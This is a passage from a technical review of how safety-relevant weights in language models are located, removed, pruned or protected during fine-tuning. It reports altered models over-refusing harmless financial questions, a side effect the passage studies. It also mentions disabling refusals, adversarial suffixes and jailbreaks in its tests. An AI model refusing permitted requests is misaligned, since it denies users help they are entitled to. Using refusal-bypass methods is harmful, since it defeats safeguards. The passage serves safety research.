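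Harmfulness fell on the new source in every model Orgad and colleagues tested. It also fell on HarmBench, a third collection with 400 requests. The average score on HarmBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.080 to 0.001 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.103 to 0.006 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The starting scores were low because the models already refuse most direct requests, so they also ran harder tests with the refusals disabled.

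The harder tests suggest that some of the effect did not carry over between sources. On the AdvBench requests held back from scoring, Orgad and colleagues could reduce Llama's harmfulness by 82 percent while lowering its accuracy on TriviaQA trivia questions by no more than 0.05. On HEx-PHI, the weights from their main experiment reduced harmfulness from 0.67 to 0.35, about 48 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from the best of many cut-offs and the second from a single choice. Still, testing on AdvBench alone would have made the ranking look considerably more general than it was.

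Even HEx-PHI is not very different from AdvBench. In the talk, Orgad said the test requests came from a different distribution but expressed similar ideas.

### From one kind of harm to another

A stricter test is to leave a subject out of the scoring examples and then test on it. Orgad and colleagues did this with sets that each covered one kind of harm, for instance by scoring weights on malware requests and testing on privacy violations. If the examples represented only malware, removing the weights selected with them should have had little effect on privacy violations.

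Removing weights found with one kind of harm substantially reduced harmful answers about another kind in almost every pair tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, removing weights chosen using malware requests also reduced harmful answers involving hate speech, physical harm and adult content. Some pairs were not tested because there were too few suitable examples.

The transfer was strongest in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, partly because of how the scoring works. According to the talk recorded by Bau Lab, this model produced only gibberish in response to harmful requests after the removal, which gave it a harm score of zero. The 32-billion-parameter model stayed more coherent and scored slightly higher. The 14-billion-parameter model did not produce gibberish on ordinary requests, so the damage was still specific to harmful ones, but the size of the drop in harm score does not measure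 how much the two kinds of harm have in common.

In all three models, the weights chosen for different kinds of harm also overlapped much more with one another than with the weights chosen for trivia answers, where the overlap was close to zero. A shared style could explain some of this overlap and some of the transfer. For example, the harmful answers used for scoring may often be lists of instructions, and a weight that supports such lists could matter for several kinds of harm. The utility set should protect that weight if ordinary lists also depend on it, but instruction following was the general ability that declined most.

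Orgad and colleagues ran a similar transfer test on emergent misalignment. In most cases, removing weights chosen using one kind of bad advice also reduced the wider misbehaviour caused by training on another. The altered models still learned to give the narrow bad advice about as well as unaltered ones, so the removal did not simply stop them from learning from the examples.

### Less able to answer, or more likely to refuse

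Harmful answers can become rarer because the model can no longer produce them or because it refuses more often. Orgad and colleagues separated these explanations by measuring harmfulness with and without the model's refusals. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness they achieved on the held-back AdvBench requests while trivia accuracy fell by no more than 0.10. OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training.

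| Model | Reduction when the model could refuse | Reduction with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |

The removal seems to have worked in Mistral mostly by raising its refusal rate, from 40 to 82 percent. It appeared almost as effective as in Llama when the models could refuse, but most of the benefit disappeared once Mistral's refusals were disabled. Calibrating on harmful answers seems to have identified mainly weights that hold back refusals in Mistral, and far fewer that are needed to write the answers. The early version of OLMo shows the same pattern, with refusals rising from 46 to 96 percent.

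The same kind of calibration set can therefore represent different things in different models. Orgad and colleagues think that safety training first teaches a model to refuse, and that later training concentrates the weights critical to harmful answers into a small group. The OLMo results fit this explanation, but they do not show what caused the change, because OLMo's training stages differed in more than one way.

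The result also depends on model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from general ability in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They could in the 7-billion-parameter model, but only with a significant trade-off, and the separation was clearest in the two largest models. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test for each model, even within one family.

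### Controls for the ranking

A fall in harmful answers is informative only if removing other weights would not have caused it. Orgad and colleagues first compared removing their selected weights with removing random ones, matching the number taken from each part of the model and the distribution of their sizes. Removing the random weights did not noticeably change harmfulness or general ability across three random draws.

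This rules out the number and size of the removed weights as explanations, but it is an easy control to pass. Most individual weights in a large model matter very little, so removing one in 100,000 at random should have almost no effect. Any method that finds influential weights would pass, including one that finds weights for grammar.

A more demanding test compares the selected weights with the next-ranked ones. Orgad and colleagues kept the top group and removed a group of similar size just below it. This also reduced harmfulness, but by less than removing the top group did. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models. In Llama, removing the lower-ranked group also damaged instruction following more. In the Qwen models, it did less general damage but reduced harmful answers so little that the trade-off was still worse. The ranking is therefore informative about which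 weights matter most, although the effect declines gradually rather than stopping at the cut-off.

They also tested whether the same method could isolate an ordinary ability. They scored weights on the models' own answers to 1,000 trivia questions, subtracted the utility weights, and tried a range of cut-offs. In all three models, factual accuracy and the ability to give harmful answers fell together, roughly in proportion. The method evidently does not find a separable group of weights for every set of examples.

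That result makes the separation of harmful answers more credible, but part of the decline was predictable. The harmfulness classifier gives higher scores to answers with specific, relevant information, so a model that forgets facts should also score lower for harmfulness. A better comparison would use an ability that harmful answers rarely require, such as writing verse or translating between two other languages. Orgad and colleagues do not claim that harmful answers are the only separable behaviour.

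*Imprint Reader* adds another useful control by scoring weights for two opposite targets, maintaining refusals and relaxing them. Removing the weights selected for each target should move the refusal rate in opposite directions. The researchers compared their method with Wanda, ActSVD, a set-difference method and random selection, always removing the same number of rows. Most of these alternatives did not distinguish the two targets, as the refusal rate moved in similar directions for both or stayed near its original value.

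The researchers' own method also failed to separate the targets when they computed its gradients on the original model instead of the Reader, the copy they had trained to describe weight changes. If they had tested only the safety target, they could have mistaken a general effect of removing rows for evidence that the method had found safety-relevant weights. But Wanda usually removes single weights, which is much less crude than removing whole rows, so the comparison does not show that Wanda would fail the same test when used that way.

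### What the side effects reveal about the utility set

Side effects show which abilities the utility set did not protect. Orgad and colleagues chose harmless financial questions to test for side effects because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading.

After the removal, Llama 3.1 8B refused 70.1 percent of the harmless questions, up from 2.3 percent. Its share of full-length answers fell from 86.4 to 12.1 percent. The Qwen models still answered nearly every question, but the 14-billion-parameter model apologised before answering in 73.0 percent of cases and the 32-billion-parameter model in 45.9 percent, though neither had apologised before the removal.

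The usual benchmarks largely missed the over-refusal of legitimate requests for financial advice. Adding such requests to the utility set and scoring the weights again would test whether a gap in that set caused the problem. If the over-refusal persisted, the same weights might be needed for both harmful answers and legitimate financial advice. Orgad and colleagues do not report this experiment.

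Other side effects are harder to predict. Someone at the February talk asked whether removing weights found with malware requests would also harm ordinary programming, which Orgad had not yet checked. In the later paper's programming tests, the models largely kept their scores after weights chosen from all kinds of harmful answers were removed. But in the experiments on emergent misalignment, removing weights chosen from bad advice about extreme sports significantly reduced the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's programming scores. Extreme sports have no obvious connection to programming, so researchers have to test abilities that seem unrelated to the removed behaviour as well as those close to it.

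### Refusing is only one part of safety

A model can respond to a harmful request by giving a harmful answer, refusing, explaining why the request is harmful, or saying whether it is harmful. Orgad and colleagues measured all four abilities in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, then removed the weights for harmful answers. They tested whether the models could detect harm by asking a yes-or-no question about harmful requests and harmless counterparts, and they used a language model to rate the explanations from 1 to 5.

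| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Orgad and colleagues conclude from these results that producing harmful content and understanding it depend on largely different weights. The separation is not perfect, since after the removal Llama misclassified nearly a third of the harmless requests as harmful, and the scores for Qwen's explanations fell by more than a point on a five-point scale.

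The altered models also tended not to use these abilities. Qwen refused 99 percent of requests to explain why something was harmful, up from 1 percent before it was altered. The researchers therefore supplied the opening words of the explanations and a neutral opening for the yes-or-no answers. The scores in the table show what the models could do with these openings, which may have slightly improved the explanations by giving the models a start they would not have written themselves.

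Removing the weights for other abilities gave less clear-cut results. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for explanation from Llama, the quality of its explanations fell to 1.2 and much of its text about harmful subjects became incoherent, although its trivia answers remained good. In Qwen, removing the weights for explanation lowered the quality to 3.7 and raised the harmfulness of its answers from 0.17 to 0.51. Some of the weights that support Qwen's explanations apparently also help it refuse.

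Detection could not be isolated in Llama because the model's general abilities declined at the same time. Removing the detection weights from Qwen made it answer "no" almost every time it was asked whether a request was harmful, even when the request was harmful. Yet it still refused 81 percent of harmful requests, so it must have retained some way to distinguish them from harmless ones. The removed weights may have helped it answer "yes" more than they helped it recognise harm. This is a risk when every example of detection has the same one-word answer.

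Two sets of weights can have similar effects on the behaviour used to find them but different effects on a related one. The two sets of refusal weights affected refusal similarly, but in Qwen, removing the larger set lowered the quality of explanations from 5.0 to 2.4, while removing the smaller one lowered it to 3.7. With the larger set removed, Qwen wrote fluent but mistaken explanations. In one case, it objected to a request about pirated software because "pirate software" was ambiguous.

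Orgad and colleagues also compared the weights chosen for the four abilities, and found an IoU below 0.033 for every pair. That is low, but far above the IoU of about 0.000005 expected from two random selections of one weight in 100,000. The comparison between refusing and giving harmful answers is less informative than the others because those two groups could not have overlapped. The researchers chose both from average scores on the same harmful answers, taking weights with negative scores for one group and positive scores for the other.

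The removal experiments are therefore better evidence of separation than the overlaps, and they show that the abilities are partly distinct but still connected. A safety set made only of refusals represents refusing, and should not be expected to identify every weight a model needs to recognise or explain danger. A researcher studying safety more broadly would need a separate calibration set for each of these abilities, and would need to test each ranking on all the abilities.

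### A test procedure

A practical test would combine the following steps, most of which at least one study has already taken.

1. Split the examples by source as well as by prompt. Scoring on one collection and testing on another reduces the chance that shared wording explains the result. Orgad and colleagues did this, whereas Wei and colleagues scored and tested on different requests from AdvBench. *Imprint Reader* goes further in one respect, since it scores weights on statements about safety and tests them on harmful requests.

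2. Hold out whole kinds of harm. The researcher should check by hand that none of the scoring examples also belong to the test category, as Orgad and colleagues did. Li and colleagues built sets for single kinds of harm too, but compared only the overlap between the resulting regions. Removing those regions and testing the models on the other categories would show whether the differences matter for behaviour.

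3. Include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, since efforts to strengthen refusals can also cause over-refusal, as Chen, Hu and colleagues point out in *ProSafePrune* (2026). These prompts should cover several subjects, because the financial questions used by Orgad and colleagues reveal little about over-refusal in medicine or computer security.

4. Repeat the whole process with different random seeds, drawing new examples for both sets each time. Orgad and colleagues ran their experiments with three seeds, but they scored 412 of the 512 AdvBench requests they had. Any two selections of that size share at least 312 requests, so repeating the draw could not vary the harmful examples very much. Li and colleagues drew their original safety set five times for SNIP and Wanda, but measured only overlap. A full test would also report how much the behaviour changes between draws.

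5. Compare the selected weights with several controls. A random group should match them in number, size and position in the model, and a group ranked just below them shows whether the order of the ranking matters. Orgad and colleagues used both, and also tried to isolate factual knowledge. The opposite targets in *Imprint Reader* would be a useful addition, because they test whether changing the examples also changes the direction of the effect.

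6. Judge what the answers contain. A study that relies on refusal phrases should at least report garbled text separately, as *Imprint Reader* does. Orgad and colleagues found that even their classifier could overrate text that had the form of harmful instructions but no usable detail, so for some tests they added a language model that judged how useful each answer would be to someone with harmful intentions. They also rejected a content filter for one test because it could not distinguish a new harmful answer from harmful text that the model had copied from its prompt. Reading a sample of the answers is the simplest way to discover such errors, and the sample should include answers to harmless requests, where an apology followed by good advice is a different failure from a refusal.

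## What the choice does to compressed and fine-tuned models

Engineers prune and quantize models to make them cheaper to run, and fine-tune them for new tasks. Both compression and fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Engineers can also use both as a practical test of a calibration set, because its examples determine which weights they keep or protect.

### Pruning with safety or utility examples

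Chhabra and Khalili used Wanda to set half the weights to zero in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They pruned each model twice, once using Llama-2's refusals of AdvBench requests and once using ordinary instructions from Alpaca-Cleaned. For Llama-2 they also tried magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and needs no examples. The table gives attack success rates on plain requests and on requests with an adversarial suffix, which is text that an attacker adds to get past refusals.

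| Model | Requests | Unpruned | Safety examples | Utility examples | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Plain | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2 | With suffix | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | Plain | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | – |
| Llama 3 | With suffix | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | – |

On the suffix test, pruning with safety examples avoided roughly three quarters of the increase that came with utility examples. On plain requests the choice made no difference for Llama-2, although either set was far better than magnitude pruning. (Llama-2's unpruned rate is higher on plain requests probably because that test leaves out the chat markup.)

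Calibrating with safety examples instead of utility examples reduced general ability only slightly on the five benchmarks that Chhabra and Khalili ran. Llama-2 averaged 59.5 percent accuracy with safety examples and 61.2 percent with utility examples, while Llama 3 averaged 61.4 and 61.7 percent, respectively. But short tests like these can miss large losses in mathematics and programming.

The researchers measured safety on only 100 test requests, so the gap of 0.11 for Llama-2 is 11 requests, or about twice its standard error. Both the test and calibration requests come from AdvBench, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. Calibrating on stock refusals could preserve those phrases, so the benefit might be smaller with a different source of requests and a judge that reads the whole answer.

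Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to a change in the refusal direction, the activation pattern that controls whether a model refuses. Their own measurements fit this poorly, because the models pruned with safety examples refused more reliably even though their refusal directions had changed more. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.35 after pruning with safety examples and 0.54 with utility examples. In Llama 3, it was 0.73 and 0.90. Some of the larger change comes from comparing different layers, since the best direction moved to another layer in both models after pruning with safety examples but stayed in the same layer with utility examples.

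They also repaired some of the damage afterwards by amplifying the part of one layer's output that lay along the original refusal direction. This cut the suffix attack rate of the utility-calibrated Llama-2 by 41 percent, to about 0.14, close to the 0.13 they got by pruning with safety examples instead. The same repair lowered Llama 3's rate by only 17 percent.

Quantization hardly changed the refusal direction. In both models, its similarity to the original was at least 0.99 with either an 8-bit method that needs no calibration set or AWQ calibrated on general text from the Pile. This suggests that safety examples would help less with quantization than with pruning. However, Chhabra and Khalili did not measure attack success for the quantized models, and similarity was a poor guide to safety in the pruned ones.

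### Putting pruned weights back

An engineer can also prune for utility first and then use safety examples to choose a few weights to restore. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, by Li and colleagues, does this for models that process images and text. It first looks for the attention heads that matter most for safety, by masking each head and measuring how much the model's internal representation of harmful instructions changes. Within the top few heads, it restores the weights in

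$$\bigl(S^s(q)\cap S^u(p_{\max})\bigr)\setminus S^u(p),$$

where $S^s(q)$ is the top $q$ percent by safety score, $S^u(p)$ contains the weights that survived pruning, and $S^u(p_{\max})$ is a somewhat longer utility list. If $p$ is 50, $p_{\max}$ is 70 and $q$ is 35, the method restores a weight that ranks in the top 35 percent for safety and between 50 and 70 percent for utility. A weight with an equally high safety score but a utility rank of 90 percent stays at zero. This differs from the usual way of isolating a safety region, which prefers weights with as little utility as possible.

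For most models, the researchers computed the scores on 128 examples of each kind from VLGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe images with instructions. They tested the models on two other collections. In Qwen2.5-VL, pruning half the weights with Wanda raised the average attack success rate from 1.9 to 14.5 percent, and restoring about two in every million pruned weights lowered it to 11.0 percent. Across the six models pruned with Wanda, the method recovered between 15 percent and all of the lost safety. The full recovery was in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, which had lost less than 3 percentage points.

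When the researchers restored weights from further down the safety ranking by raising $q$ from 35 to 50, this model's attack success rate rose from 14.6 to 16.0 percent. The rate was 17.6 percent before any restoration. The order of the ranking therefore seems to carry some information, although comparing these weights with randomly chosen ones from the same heads would test this more directly.

The researchers also tried restoring entire attention heads. In Qwen2.5-VL, this restored 650 times as many weights but left a slightly higher attack success rate on one test, 9.4 percent instead of 9.0. They take this as a sign that some weights harm safety. The test had 500 prompts, so the difference is two answers.

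The evidence from text-only models is weaker. On 100 AdvBench requests, the restoration reduced successful attacks from 6 to 4 for a pruned Qwen2.5-7B and from 23 to 19 for a pruned Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on a reading test fell by about a point for each model.

### Protecting directions during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removes no weights but may overwrite whatever produces refusals. GuardSpace, which Zhang and colleagues built on the covariance of activations, projects every training update onto the null space, the directions in which a layer's inputs recorded on harmful prompts have no activity. This keeps the layer's response to those inputs the same.

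Suppose a layer has two inputs, and harmful prompts always make them equal, as in $(1,1)$. The null space is the direction $(1,-1)$, and the projection onto it is

$$P=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If fine-tuning would add $(2,0)$ to the weights of one output, the projected update is $(1,-1)$. On the harmful input $(1,1)$, this changes the output by $1-1=0$. On a task input $(3,1)$, it changes the output by 2 instead of the original update's 6, so the model still learns something. But on a new harmful prompt that produces $(2,1)$, the output changes by 1, because the projection guarantees no change only for linear combinations of the inputs in the calibration set.

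Zhang and colleagues built GuardSpace's projection from 520 entries in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text. They used AdvBench for the part of the method that chooses the starting point for training. They then fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on three tasks with some harmful examples mixed in, and used a classifier to flag unsafe answers to unseen malicious prompts. On average, 40.5 percent of answers were unsafe after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and 2.4 percent after fine-tuning with GuardSpace, which matched the model's rate before any fine-tuning. Task accuracy was slightly higher with GuardSpace, at 69.8 percent compared with 67.5 percent for ordinary LoRA.

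The source of the prompts used for the projection mattered little. Zhang and colleagues tried AdvBench, OR-Bench, RealToxicityPrompts and a mixture, and all four led to fewer unsafe answers and higher accuracy than the best competing method. The number of prompts mattered more. With 120 prompts, 24.8 percent of answers were unsafe, but with more than 220 the share settled at 4 to 6 percent. This is consistent with how the projection works, since each new prompt can add directions that training may no longer disturb.

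Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, point out a weakness in constraining only the weights. If a layer's input was originally $h_0$ and its weights were $W_0$, small changes to both alter its output, before any later nonlinear step, by about

$$\Delta W\,h_0 + W_0\,\Delta h .$$

A null-space projection makes the first term zero. The second term remains because training also changes earlier layers, which changes the inputs to later ones. In the two-input example, a prompt that produced $(1,1)$ before training may produce $(2,1)$ afterward, and the projection does not protect against that change.

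Peng and colleagues therefore use harmful prompts in two ways. First, they project updates to one feed-forward matrix in each layer they protect onto the null space, which they extend to include directions with very little activity on these prompts. Second, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, on 30 percent web text and 70 percent harmful prompts that the model refuses. During fine-tuning, they penalise changes in the 100 features most relevant to safety.

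Constraining both weights and activations reduced unsafe answers from 52.5 to 10.8 percent in Llama-2 and from 64.5 to 24.2 percent in Mistral, averaged over three tasks. In a separate comparison, Gemma 2 gave 17.0 percent unsafe answers with the weight constraint alone, 20.0 percent with the activation constraint alone and 10.1 percent with both. Peng and colleagues conclude that both constraints are necessary, but in the same comparison Mistral gave fewer unsafe answers with the weight constraint alone (19.3 percent) than with both (23.8 percent).

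Kim and colleagues' WSR-Tune method rewrites the weights in terms of the main activation patterns during refusals and freezes the coefficients with the largest gradients. Their calibration examples come from Circuit Breakers, a collection of harmful prompts with refusals. They tested the method on AdvBench requests, both directly and with three kinds of jailbreak. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the Llama-2 chat model had an average attack success rate of 20.8 percent without protection and 6.9 percent with it. Protection also lowered its mathematics accuracy from 41.2 to 39.0 percent. They also report that the method works with BeaverTails, another source of safety data. Newer models had lower attack success rates without protection, and the method reduced them by less, from 9.3 to 5.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.4 to 5.0 percent in Gemma 2.

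Freezing 1 percent of the coefficients worked as well as freezing 10 percent, with attack success rates of 6.8 and 6.9 percent. The change of coordinates may gather the safety-relevant information into very few numbers, but it may also affect training regardless of what is frozen. Common optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each number separately, so rotating the coordinates changes the path that training follows, which it would not do with plain gradient descent. Training in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would separate the two explanations.

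*LSSF* repairs a model after fine-tuning by projecting a safety correction onto the main output patterns during refusals. The correction is the difference in weights between the aligned model and a copy trained to comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning on news classification, Llama 3.1 8B refused 4 percent of AdvBench requests and 12 percent of CATQA requests. After the repair, it refused every request in both sets, and its classification accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.85.

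In a further experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87 to 98 percent but cut its instruction-following score from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the projected part of that update to the original model gave the same 98 percent refusal rate and an instruction-following score of 81.9. The paper's explanation for why this works is weaker than the result, because it assumes that changes which suppress general ability never appear among the main output patterns. Those patterns are just the largest ones, regardless of what they do.

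The next table compares the evidence for the four methods. The percentages are not comparable between rows, because the tasks, prompts and judges differ.

| Method | Calibration examples | Test prompts | Model | Harmful answers without protection | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardSpace | AdvBench and RealToxicityPrompts | Unseen malicious prompts | Llama-2 7B | 40.5% | 2.4% |
| Weight and activation constraints | Harmful prompts the model refuses | Mixture of four collections | Llama-2 7B | 52.5% | 10.8% |
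| WSR-Tune | Circuit Breakers | AdvBench, with and without jailbreaks | Llama-2 7B | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| *LSSF* | PKU-SafeRLHF | AdvBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0% |

### Mixed results from freezing

Wei and colleagues found that freezing high-scoring weights gave a model little protection during fine-tuning, and suggested that training could build new routes around the frozen weights. Later experiments have had very different results, partly because they froze different things.

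| Study | Model | What stayed frozen | Harmful answers, nothing frozen | Harmful answers, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2 7B with added safety training | 10% of weights | 53.8% | 34.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2 7B with added safety training | 50% of weights | 53.8% | 18.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2 7B chat | High-scoring weights | 20.8% | 9.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2 7B chat | Safety neurons | 20.8% | 27.2% |
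| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Safety neurons | 9.3% | 54.4% |
| Peng and colleagues | Llama-2 7B chat | Safety layers | 52.5% | 24.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2 7B chat | Leading safety directions | 56.0% | 52.0% |

Freezing weights in the original coordinates can evidently help a good deal. In the Llama-2 chat model, it achieved 84 percent of WSR-Tune's improvement with slightly higher mathematics accuracy, although Kim and colleagues present it as inadequate. Li and Kim, who sorted neurons into four groups, also reported that freezing safety-critical units helped a model keep its refusals.

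The rows for safety neurons come from SN-Tune, a published method that Kim and colleagues ran for comparison. It did worse than unrestricted fine-tuning in all six chat or instruction-tuned models they tested. Freezing neurons seems unlikely to do so much damage by itself. Kim and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method, which may account for some of the difference.

Freezing whole layers roughly halved the harmful answers in Peng and colleagues' experiments, but it also reduced accuracy on the new task. Llama-2 scored 70.8 percent on school mathematics after ordinary fine-tuning and 38.3 percent with the safety layers frozen. A model that learns less of the new task is also less likely to stop refusing harmful requests, so a low rate of harmful answers is impressive only if the model has learned the task.

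The last row of the table comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues removed the null-space projection from GuardSpace. They kept the leading safety directions frozen and started training from the components that the method had ranked as least relevant to safety, but harmful answers still reached 52.0 percent. When they instead kept the projection and dropped the special starting point, harmful answers reached only 5.2 percent. A trainable adapter can still add a change along a direction that is frozen in the original matrix, whereas the projection blocks any change that would affect how the model processes the recorded inputs.

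A utility-isolated safety region may be an especially poor choice for freezing because it leaves out every weight that safety shares with general ability, and fine-tuning can damage refusals through those weights too. WSR-Tune ranks coefficients on safety examples alone, without subtracting a utility ranking, so it can protect the shared ones.

### Pruning scores and fragile layers

A small disturbance to a weight with a high pruning score does not necessarily do much harm. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to one layer at a time and measured how much the loss on safety examples rose, then did the same with the rounding errors from quantization. The layers most sensitive to these disturbances did not match the pattern of SNIP or Wanda scores across the model.

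The mathematics gives a reason to expect this for SNIP. Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss on the safety examples for weights $\theta$, and let $\rho v$ be random noise of size $\rho$. Liu and colleagues define the fragility of a model as the average rise in loss, which for small noise is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_v\!\left[f(\theta+\rho v)\right]-f(\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_j^2}.$$

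Noise is as likely to push a weight up as down, so the effects of the loss's slope cancel out. This leaves the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. SNIP, by contrast, uses only the slope.

Take two layers with a single weight each, both equal to 1. If changing the first weight by $\delta$ changes the loss by $-0.5\delta$, its SNIP score is 0.5, but random noise leaves the average loss unchanged. If changing the second by $\delta$ changes the loss by $2\delta^2$, its SNIP score is 0, but noise of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02 on average. So SNIP ranks the first layer higher, and the noise test ranks the second higher. Setting the second weight to zero would raise the loss by 2, compared with 0.5 for the first.

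Wanda does not use the loss, and it was designed to compare weights that feed the same output. An average over a layer also depends on the size of the activations there, so the mismatch does not show that Wanda ranks the weights within a layer badly. It does mean that an engineer who wants a model to stay safe under noise or quantization should measure sensitivity to those changes directly. Liu and colleagues use their measurements to choose which layers to train further, in a final stage that compares the loss at slightly disturbed versions of the weights.

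### Protection without a unique region

Different safety sets lead to quite different safety regions, yet several of these methods protect refusals well, because more than one choice of weights may preserve enough of what produces refusals.

In the earlier example, ten weights each add 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total is at least 6. Freezing any six of them keeps the total at 6 even if fine-tuning reduces the other four to zero. There are 210 ways to choose the six, and two choices may have only two weights in common, an IoU of 0.2. An engineer could freeze any of these sets and the model would still refuse, so the low overlap would not matter.

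Freezing can fail in the same example if fine-tuning pushes the other four weights to −1 instead of zero, because the total then drops to 2 and the model stops refusing. Freezing preserves the contributions of the frozen weights, but it does not stop other weights from working against them. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, since fine-tuning on harmful examples is more likely to create opposing contributions than fine-tuning on mathematics.

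A null-space projection does not require choosing weights, because it preserves a layer's outputs on the recorded inputs regardless of which weights produce them. Two calibration sets give similar protection if their activations span similar directions, even if they would rank individual weights differently. Protecting some directions unnecessarily also does little harm to the new task if the task can use others. In GuardSpace, task accuracy stayed steady as the number of harmful prompts grew.

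This also makes it harder to tell how much the protection depends on the examples being about safety. Harmful prompts also trigger ordinary language processing, and calibrating on RealToxicityPrompts led to the fewest unsafe answers of the four sources, even though its entries are sentence openings rather than requests a model would refuse. A direct test would build the same projection from an equal number of tokens of ordinary instructions. If refusals survived fine-tuning nearly as well, most of the protection would come from limiting how much training can change the way the model handles text in general.
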